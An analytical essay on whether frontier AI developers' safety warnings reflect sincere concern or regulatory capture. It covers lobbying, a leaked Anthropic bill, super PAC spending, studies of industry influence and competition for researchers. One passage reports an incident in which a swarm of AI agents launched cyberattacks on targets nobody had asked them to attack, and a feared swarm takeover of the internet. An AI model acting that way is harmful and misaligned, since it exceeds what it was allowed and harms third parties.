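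By 2026 the argument had moved on to what Congress would give in return for preempting state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. It would override state laws on frontier AI but require government-licensed outside evaluators to examine developers' models and practices. A safety group complained in June that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, and by October safety advocates were judging Anthropic's own bill against it.

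### The accusation of capture

Vice President JD Vance made the capture argument at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Without naming a company, he said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is a good test, and Altman's licensing proposal would not have passed it easily. But Vance offered it as a reason to distrust safety rules in general, and officials could equally apply it to an incumbent that wants no rules, or wants Congress to abolish the ones it already faces.

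In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and said it was "principally responsible" for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging startups. Clark called the attack perplexing, and a week later Amodei published a fuller reply. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that it would make no sense for Anthropic to damage startups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

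The reply is convincing on SB 53. A startup with $20 million in revenue has almost no obligations under the law, while Anthropic has to comply with all of it. Lawfare notes that Amodei has also repeatedly asked lawmakers to reduce the hurdles for smaller companies that do not work at the frontier. The point about customers is weaker. Anthropic profits from startups that build products with Claude, but it would also profit if fewer of them trained models that compete with Claude.

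### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the administration soon had more serious consequences for the company. It had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because this would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, according to Nolan, Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers considered a danger to national security.

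Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government's actions were retaliatory and violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

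The dispute began over the terms of a contract, although people often cite it as proof that the government punishes developers for warning about AI. Anthropic refused two uses of its product, which was more expensive than writing an essay and is better evidence of its view of surveillance and weapons than of its view of extinction. The district court's finding of retaliation does support the broader claim that the government treated the company worse because of what it said.

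### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei asked for more regulation while the case was in court. In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He wanted compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

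Amodei (2026) went further in his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing in September that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

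He proposed three steps, each with a different bill to pay:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. It would pay in staff time, the risk of leaks and probably some embarrassment.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Their investors would wait longer for returns, and patients would wait longer for treatments, if Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years.
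- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Countries that kept to an agreement would bear the risk that others secretly broke it.

A limit on the rate of progress can also protect whoever is ahead. Suppose the leading developer's models score 100 on a capability measure and a rival's score 80. If a law allows both to improve by 20% a year, they reach 144 and about 115 after two years, and the rival is still 20% behind. If the law slows only models that score above 120, the rival can catch up. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which reassures shareholders but not people who suspect him of protecting a lead.

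In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. The timing of Amodei's call for a slowdown is consistent with self-interest. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and he called for a slowdown once Anthropic was ahead. He says the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, so they could not have used the extra time well. Both the danger and Anthropic's interest in a slowdown grew between 2023 and 2026, so the timing fits either explanation.

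Altman and Musk responded favourably to the essay. This is some evidence that the plan wouldn't simply freeze Anthropic's lead, since rivals would be foolish to welcome that. The evidence is weak because they could praise the proposal without committing to follow it.

### What the president said, and what companies signed

Trump wrote angrily that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) reports that this was the third time in three days that he had resisted calls for safety rules. He also called AI risk a hoax and asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). China's foreign ministry complained of "fear-mongering" too.

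Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, argued that Altman and Amodei could control AI's pace without any regulatory framework. Each could slow his own company, but a company that slowed alone would lose customers to the others, and rivals that agreed to slow down together might break competition law. Amodei had written in the essay that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and needed the government's support.

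Trump and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had a private dinner in late September (CBS News, *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" with Trump at the White House on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The companies took on modest obligations that they could drop at any time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If this journalist's summary is fair, Trump wanted companies to change what they said as well as what they did.

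Amodei became more conciliatory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he credited the accord with promoting steps like his embedded evaluators and praised the White House for setting up an incident-reporting hotline with China. He called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet he also asked for more than he had in June, calling for legislation with five elements, including compulsory audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

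### The bill that leaked

On 16 October, between the two essays, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own and said it represented the policy framework the company had been promoting since June.

Under the draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the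 fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

To stop the model, Commerce would then have to petition a federal court with a detailed case of its own, separate from anything the evaluator had said, Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and noted that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of failing to block the model.

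Hashim finds Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in several places. Evaluators could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim prefers Anthropic's draft on company security, failures to contain a model and automated AI research.

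Developers would have paid for the evaluators, a small expense for companies of that size. Most of the burden would have fallen on the public, because a dangerous model would have been more likely to stay in use during legal disputes. Smaller developers would have lost little and might even have benefited from cheap audits. The draft therefore fits Stigler's broad claim that industries shape regulation for their own benefit, but not the charge that Anthropic uses safety law to crush startups.

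Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. The company had good reason to worry, because the department enforcing the new law would have been controlled by a president who had told every agency to drop Anthropic's products and whose administration had delayed the release of its Mythos model. This explains why Anthropic wanted judges to decide and didn't want Commerce to write standards, but not the limits on states, which had done the company no comparable harm. An independent agency would also have offered some protection from a hostile president without making dangerous models so hard to stop.

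In June Amodei said publicly that the government should be able to block dangerous AI. Anthropic's draft bill gave it that power, but in a form it would have struggled to use. Safety advocates attacked the draft after it leaked, and within three days of the leak Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, called the wording on preemption "not precise enough" and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. His explanation may be true, but the company had been showing the text to lawmakers and announced the revision only after safety advocates could read it.

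### Does the punishment count against the capture account?

Ten days after the leak, Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that its public positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures", and warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, lists the forms this might take: investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for staff. The filing mentions the Pentagon case, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and the possibility that the Commerce Department will reimpose export controls, but it does not name Trump. Anthropic also told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expected to continue.

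Anthropic's conduct is hard to explain if it warned about AI only to win favours from the government. It knew by October 2025 that Sacks regarded its warnings as a racket, and by February 2026 that Trump would use federal power against it. A company pursuing regulatory capture would have switched to an argument that this administration liked, such as competition with China. Amodei had long made that argument too, but he kept talking about catastrophe and in September asked for more than before.

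Suppose a listener thinks Anthropic's warnings are equally likely to be sincere or a strategy for regulatory capture. If a sincere company would keep warning despite such treatment 80% of the time and a strategic one 30% of the time, Anthropic's continued warnings should raise the listener's estimate of sincerity to about 73%. These figures are guesses, but an honest sceptic should still come to think sincerity more likely than before.

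There are reasons not to draw a stronger conclusion from Anthropic's defiance of the Trump administration. Other lawmakers mattered too. Legislators in California and New York were passing AI laws, Republicans and Democrats in Congress were drafting them together, and lobbyists could wait for the next president. The punishment was also bearable. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of its revenue in a single quarter, although the designation threatened much more business than that. Some customers and recruits may have liked the company better for defying the president. The leaked draft also suggests that pressure did change Anthropic's behaviour where it was least visible.

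OpenAI's record looks much more like that of a company adjusting to whoever is in power than that of one running a long campaign for a barrier against competitors. Altman asked for licensing when senators were receptive and called government approval disastrous when they were not. In September 2026 he welcomed the idea of a slowdown, after OpenAI's own agents had caused the incident that prompted it. If a company adjusts its position in this way, its statements are weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks its models are.

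### The super PACs

Both sides also spent money on the November 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that may spend without limit but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total for AI groups at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
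|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit |
| New York's 12th district | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

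*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The condition keeps Anthropic's name off campaign advertisements, though a gift to one part of a political network can free other donors' money for the rest. Leading the Future was less open about its spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that it routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

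Brockman's donations are evidence against the theory that OpenAI wants strict rules as a barrier to competitors. He gave his own money, not the company's, but the president of a firm that wanted licensing requirements would be unlikely to finance the main campaign against regulation. Amodei's gift is less informative, because he would support stronger safeguards whether he feared AI or wanted to burden his rivals.

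More than a quarter of all the money went into one Democratic primary, where the industry's opponents of regulation spent $8 million against Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who had co-written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future evidently wanted to show other legislators that backing such a law could hurt them politically. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so a supporter of safety rules still won the primary. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

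After that, both networks became cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of the campaign finance watchdog Public Citizen said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

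*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats took control of Congress and that most of the Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though most of the Republicans it had backed also lost. Because Republicans did so badly overall that year, these defeats are weak evidence of voters' views on AI safety. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which is clearer evidence of hostility to the industry, but people can oppose data centres because of noise and higher electricity bills without having any opinion about extinction risk.

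Many candidates backed by AI groups won, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the AI and cryptocurrency super PACs' undefeated record was in safe races, while most of their money in competitive races backed losers. The super PACs influence legislators partly because legislators fear what they might spend, and Leading the Future, which started with about $100 million, ended the campaign with just over $20 million. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

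## What do systematic studies of industry influence find?

The leaked bill and the super PACs are single episodes, and critics and defenders of the companies can each pick the ones that suit them. To try to avoid this problem, researchers have interviewed experts, coded news articles and Senate hearings, counted the sources in letters to regulators, and compared two statements by the same organisation. They found that companies mostly make familiar complaints about regulation and hardly mention extinction, though several of the studies could easily have missed such mentions.

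### What experts feared in 2024

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists from universities, government and civil society about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others, or get them to adopt the industry's standards and measurements. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying legislators. Ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine said companies control which information officials see.

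The experts mainly feared that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators who accuse AI companies of "regulatory capture" are instead referring to strict rules, such as licences, that keep new competitors out.

Their own definition covers both cases, but only where the influence succeeds and the resulting policy harms the public interest. The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest requires. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous will call a weak law capture, while someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may call it a success.

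Seventeen interviews can show what informed people believed, but not how often companies do these things. The experts had probably read much of the same news coverage, so the accounts of the fifteen who described agenda-setting weren't independent. The category is also very broad. It includes both a company that talks about extinction to distract officials from copyright and one that talks about China to distract them from extinction.

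### What companies say in the news

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and political donations to breaking existing laws, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Two researchers read each article separately and resolved disagreements by discussion. They found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

In 49 articles, Birhane and colleagues also found an argument used to justify the conduct. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15) and appeals to the national interest, such as the danger of falling behind other countries. They sorted the arguments into 11 groups, none of which is about catastrophe.

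This is hard to reconcile with the view that talk of doom is the industry's main tool for influencing governments, since such talk should then appear at least occasionally in articles about AI regulation. The sample was large enough to detect occasional use. Most of the articles were a sample of 75 from the 181 Reuters reports that met the researchers' criteria. If nine of those 181 had contained such an argument, a random sample of 75 would have missed all nine about 1% of the time.

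The problem is how the researchers selected the articles. The Reuters reports came from three periods around international AI summits. The first began in October 2023, months after the pause letter, the one-sentence statement on extinction and Altman's request for licences, which all date from that spring. The researchers narrowed down 24,629 search results by keeping only articles with certain words in the title, including "OpenAI", "Musk", "summit" and "rule". "Anthropic", "safety", "risk" and "extinction" were not on the list, so a report headlined "AI could wipe out humanity, Anthropic chief warns" would have been excluded. The other 25 articles came from a collection the researchers had shared among themselves because they thought the articles were relevant to capture.

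The coding also made warnings harder to find. Birhane and colleagues recorded only arguments that supported capture, and their list of mechanisms includes playing down AI's risks but not exaggerating them. A researcher could have filed an exaggerated warning under "hyping technologies" or "ethics washing" (posing as a guardian of safety without doing much about it). It would then have counted as a mechanism and might never have appeared among the justifications.

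Even a perfect count would reveal little about any one company. Birhane and colleagues include Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in "Big AI", along with OpenAI and Anthropic. If 3 out of 30 companies relied mainly on warnings of catastrophe and the other 27 complained about red tape, warnings would look marginal in a count of the whole industry. The study is therefore fair evidence that the industry as a whole does not depend on warnings of catastrophe, but very weak evidence about Anthropic.

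Its numbers are also rough. Before discussing their differences, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection and in 3% of the Reuters reports, so a different mix of sources would have changed the results. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Many of the 249 instances might not be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, because nobody checked whether they led to a worse policy.

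### What senators heard

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, including one at which Altman proposed licences and another at which Amodei testified. Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators accepted: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it to protect American values.

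Catastrophe is not one of the three themes, although people at the hearings talked about it. Leach quotes Altman's fear that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and the belief of the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. She treats these remarks mainly as proof of how strongly both men believed in inevitability, since in her view neither would consider rules to slow the technology down. But Altman proposed licences at the same hearing, which is hard to reconcile with her view. Leach was looking for ideas that drew on older beliefs about technological progress or presented the industry's interests as the public's, so she was more likely to identify promises as a theme than warnings.

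Leach found that senators sometimes dropped the qualifications from what companies told them. For example, Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems couldn't do so. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Legislators might also drop the qualifications from warnings, turning "could" into "will", but Leach did not examine that.

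Her claim that senators took these ideas from the industry is less secure, because in some of her examples the senator spoke first. Senator Cory Booker said at the opening hearing that the AI genie could not be put back in the bottle, and the executive she quotes using the same image, William Dally of Nvidia, testified at the third. Senator Chris Coons worried at the opening hearing that China would build its political values into AI, while Rijul Gupta, who runs the startup DeepMedia, warned against China's approach to regulation at the fifth. The senators may have heard such ideas from companies elsewhere, or everyone at the hearings may have got them from American politics. The largest promise Leach quotes came from an academic, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had signed the pause letter. He estimated that AI able to match people in every area would be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

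Leach coded the hearings alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have found the same three ideas. She also reports 21 witnesses in one place and 16 in another, which leaves the industry's share of them uncertain.

### Safety research as a reason to wait

A company can resist regulation by arguing that the science of measuring its product's danger is too immature to write into law, without denying that the product is dangerous. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies use safety techniques in this way. It builds on work by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that programmers can design software to reduce the burden a law places on them, as the makers of file-sharing networks tried to do with copyright.

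Their best example is evaluations, the tests of a model's capabilities that frontier safety frameworks depend on. Anthropic's framework describes its evaluations as providing "strong evidence" of a model's abilities. Yet in his 2024 response to California's SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the newness of this science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that the science was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature.

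Yew and Judge describe the result as a loop. Companies present the tests as good enough to support voluntary promises but too immature to support a law, so governments and universities work on improving the tests. That work then makes the voluntary promises look more scientific. The companies pay for some of this work. For example, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI helped finance a fund that gives grants to independent safety researchers.

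The two claims about evaluations are compatible, though. If a test proves useless, a company can rewrite its own policy in weeks, while a legislature might take years to amend a statute. The argument becomes suspicious if a company still says the science is too immature after years of progress. By June 2026 Amodei was asking for mandatory tests, so he did not think it would always be too early. But the draft bill Anthropic circulated that autumn still barred the government from setting standards for testers.

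Companies can also use other safety-related practices to argue for lighter rules. In 2021, Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that it was very important to innovation, and the final act exempts many open-source systems. Meta calls its Llama models open source, but critics dispute the label, so a company might get the exemption without being as open as the term suggests. Officials also sometimes put too much faith in safety methods. Yew and Judge report that a document from the European Parliament's archive unit said Constitutional AI "ensures" that AI follows a set of written principles. The method uses one AI model to check another's answers against those principles, but no known training method can guarantee that a model will follow them.

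Yew and Judge chose their examples to illustrate an argument, so the examples can't show how common the practice is. They studied how the techniques affect the law, not why companies adopted them. They do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people; a good test can make a model safer and also weaken the case for regulating it.

### Who brings the evidence?

Companies that want policy to wait for evidence might be expected to provide evidence themselves. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments that people and organisations sent to US federal agencies about 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI. They used language models to identify the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

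Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with the industry's own calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

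The researchers also tested a theory known as information capture, in which companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. They found little support for it in public comments alone. Companies can also reach officials through private meetings and lobbying, or leave the detailed argument to trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did.

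The comparison may be unfair to frontier developers. Tran and colleagues counted every kind of company as a business, and a technical report on a company's website could count as a website rather than as research. A developer that cited its own model safety reports might therefore appear to have cited no research. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what the cited websites contain, what points commenters used their sources to support, or whether regulators took any notice.

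The study found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how much they cited their own work. The researchers had expected businesses to do so more, as food companies do in debates on public health. Thirty-eight organisations, including universities, civil society groups and companies, made 55% of all self-citations.

### Do businesses sound more worried than they are?

The study that comes closest to testing sincerity, *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026), uses the European Commission's 2020–21 consultation on regulating AI. It covers 348 respondents who both answered survey questions and submitted a written text. In the survey, they rated their concern about safety and about rights, and how important it is to be able to explain an AI system's decisions. A language model then rated each text on the same three subjects, from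 0 to 5.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina converted both sets of ratings into standard units, which show how far a respondent is from the group average, and subtracted the survey score from the text score. Business associations had the largest gap, at +1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.33), based on 38 associations. Public authorities had a gap of −0.70, based on only 15 authorities. At face value, the associations sounded more worried in their own words than in their survey answers, and the authorities sounded less worried. That would support the suspicion that businesses exaggerate the danger, and count against the theory of manufactured doubt, which predicts that companies play danger down in public.

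But a gap of one standard unit is not one point on the five-point scale, and it doesn't show that the associations' language was unusually strong. The gap would be 1.0 if their texts were 0.6 units above the average text and their survey answers 0.4 units below the average answer. It would also be 1.0 if their texts were average and their survey answers were a full unit below average. The method forces the average gap across all respondents to be zero, so if every respondent had exaggerated by the same amount in writing, the calculation would not have revealed it.

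A worse problem is that the text ratings barely correlated with the survey scores. If both measured the same concern, respondents with high survey scores should usually have had high text scores too. The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship, was 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability. The language model gave almost identical ratings each of the five times the researchers ran it, so it was probably measuring something other than how worried the respondents were.

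One reason is that the model judged whether a text discussed safety risks, while the survey measured how concerned the respondent was. An association that spends four pages arguing that existing product-safety law already covers AI accidents discusses safety at length without being worried. Associations also employ professionals who try to address every topic in a consultation, while a frightened citizen may write two sentences about one of them. Either habit could produce the gap without any exaggeration. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina also used the model to predict the survey answers from the text, but the correlations stayed below 0.17. They decline to treat the gap as evidence of strategy.

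Respondents submitted both their survey answers and their texts to the Commission, and the researchers collected both from its public website, so an association that wanted to mislead officials could have done so in either. The consultation closed before ChatGPT was released, and its questions covered concerns such as accidents and discrimination, not extinction. Even if business associations exaggerated those concerns, that would be little evidence of whether Altman or Amodei exaggerates the danger of superhuman AI.

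### What would reveal a motive?

Coding more articles would not show whether the people quoted in them believed what they said. Comparing public statements with private ones could reveal a deliberate strategy, as it did when Supran and Oreskes studied ExxonMobil's internal documents. Outsiders have seen far too few internal messages from AI developers to make that comparison.

That comparison would still not detect motivated reasoning. To detect it, researchers would need to follow the same people while their interests changed. For example, they could ask staff at two developers for confidential estimates of the risk of catastrophe, before and after one of the companies sold shares to the public. If the average fell from 20% to 12% at that company and from 20% to 18% at the other, 2 points of the fall at each company might reflect news that everyone had read. The remaining 6 points at the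 first company would suggest that owning valuable shares had changed people's minds, provided that the same people answered both times and nothing else happened at only one of the companies.

To test whether people's existing views on AI's dangers influence where they end up working, researchers would have to ask students for those views before any company makes them an offer, and then track where they go to work.

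## How does competition for researchers shape what developers say?

Hiring data, resignations and public statements by staff give some idea of how researchers affect what their employers say, though nobody has yet tracked how students' views on AI relate to the jobs they later take. Few people know how to train and improve a leading model, and those who do can take that knowledge to a rival. They also see test results, deadlines and internal arguments that investors and regulators don't, so when a company tells the public it is careful, they know whether that is true.

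### What a safety mission is worth

Suppose a company that a researcher thinks is careless offers her $10 million a year, but she would accept $6 million from one she thinks is careful. The careful company saves $4 million a year because of her opinion. With 500 researchers like her, it would save $2 billion a year, so a safety narrative can pay for itself even if no customer cares about it.

People who join for the mission may also leave if the company abandons it. Suppose a company could save $300 million by breaking a safety promise, but 100 researchers would resign, and replacing each would cost $5 million. The company would lose $200 million overall, so it would keep the promise. Outsiders then have some reason to trust the promise even if they doubt the chief executive's sincerity. But the threat of resignations works only when staff can see that the company has broken its word and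 enough of them care. A company could still weaken a commitment a little each year, or break one that only a few executives understand.

Saying that AI will be very powerful also helps developers recruit. Ambitious researchers want to work on something important, and those who fear AI have the most reason to work on safety if they expect it to become powerful soon. Recruits and investors therefore like much the same message, that AI will change the world and that this company can be trusted with it.

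### Pay, retention and movement

Frontier developers put a lot of effort into hiring. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks the technology workforce, found that recruiters and other human resources staff made up 9.2% of employees across six AI developers, a higher share than at the largest technology companies. In the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally made offers to researchers at rival companies. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match them because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. He said his employees were staying anyway.

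The table compares four developers. The retention figures come from SignalFire (2025). The others come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers. Nolan (2026) reported Zeki Data's findings in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Developer | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
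|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | no figure |

Anthropic ranks first in every column, but this is weaker evidence that its mission keeps staff than it appears. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that Anthropic's 80% retention rate covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was very small. If it hired 200 people in that time, its lead over DeepMind is four people. Fortune (2025) also reported that Anthropic's rivals were using strict noncompete clauses, which stop people from joining a competitor for a time, so some DeepMind staff may have stayed because they had to. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that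 retention is hard to judge at companies as young as Anthropic and OpenAI. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to explain in these ways.

The ratio of hires to departures mostly reflects how fast a company is growing. Suppose two companies each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them. If the first grows by 152% that year, it hires 1,620 people, or about 16 for each departure. If the second grows by 27%, it hires 370, or fewer than four for each departure, even though its researchers leave at the same rate.

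SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. It said some of this was to be expected, because Anthropic was the exciting new startup and DeepMind had many long-serving staff. In the year to August 2026, according to Zeki, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta attracted nearly as many of them as Anthropic did, though it has no reputation for worrying about extinction. Citing five current and former DeepMind employees, Nolan lists four reasons people were leaving, none of them about safety: cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

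Researchers care about more than pay, including the freedom to publish. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers, which made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in its products. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that DeepMind's hiring position worsened at about the same time. DeepMind was also moving people from open-ended science to its Gemini models, so nobody can say how much the publishing rules contributed. If they did contribute, competition for researchers gives developers a reason to allow the publication of unflattering results.

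### Anthropic's founders and effective altruism

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reports that several former employees said the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, which draws on reporting by Altman's biographer Keach Hagey, adds personal reasons, including slights and power struggles, especially between Amodei and Brockman. The disagreement was serious, since seven people gave up senior jobs at a leading AI company over it, but people who fall out over power may well describe the quarrel as one about principle.

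Most of Anthropic's early staff had already worked on AI safety. Nolan writes that many belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence to decide how their money can help others most. They came to regard AI as a grave danger that too few people were working on. Dario and Daniela Amodei also had personal ties to the movement. According to a history of the split in To Vima, they shared a house in San Francisco with Daniela's fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who had founded a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

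The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later moved to Anthropic from the same philanthropy, Open Philanthropy. In 2022, years before he worked for an AI company, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. His estimate, like Amodei's 2013 debate, is evidence that Anthropic hired people who were already afraid of AI.

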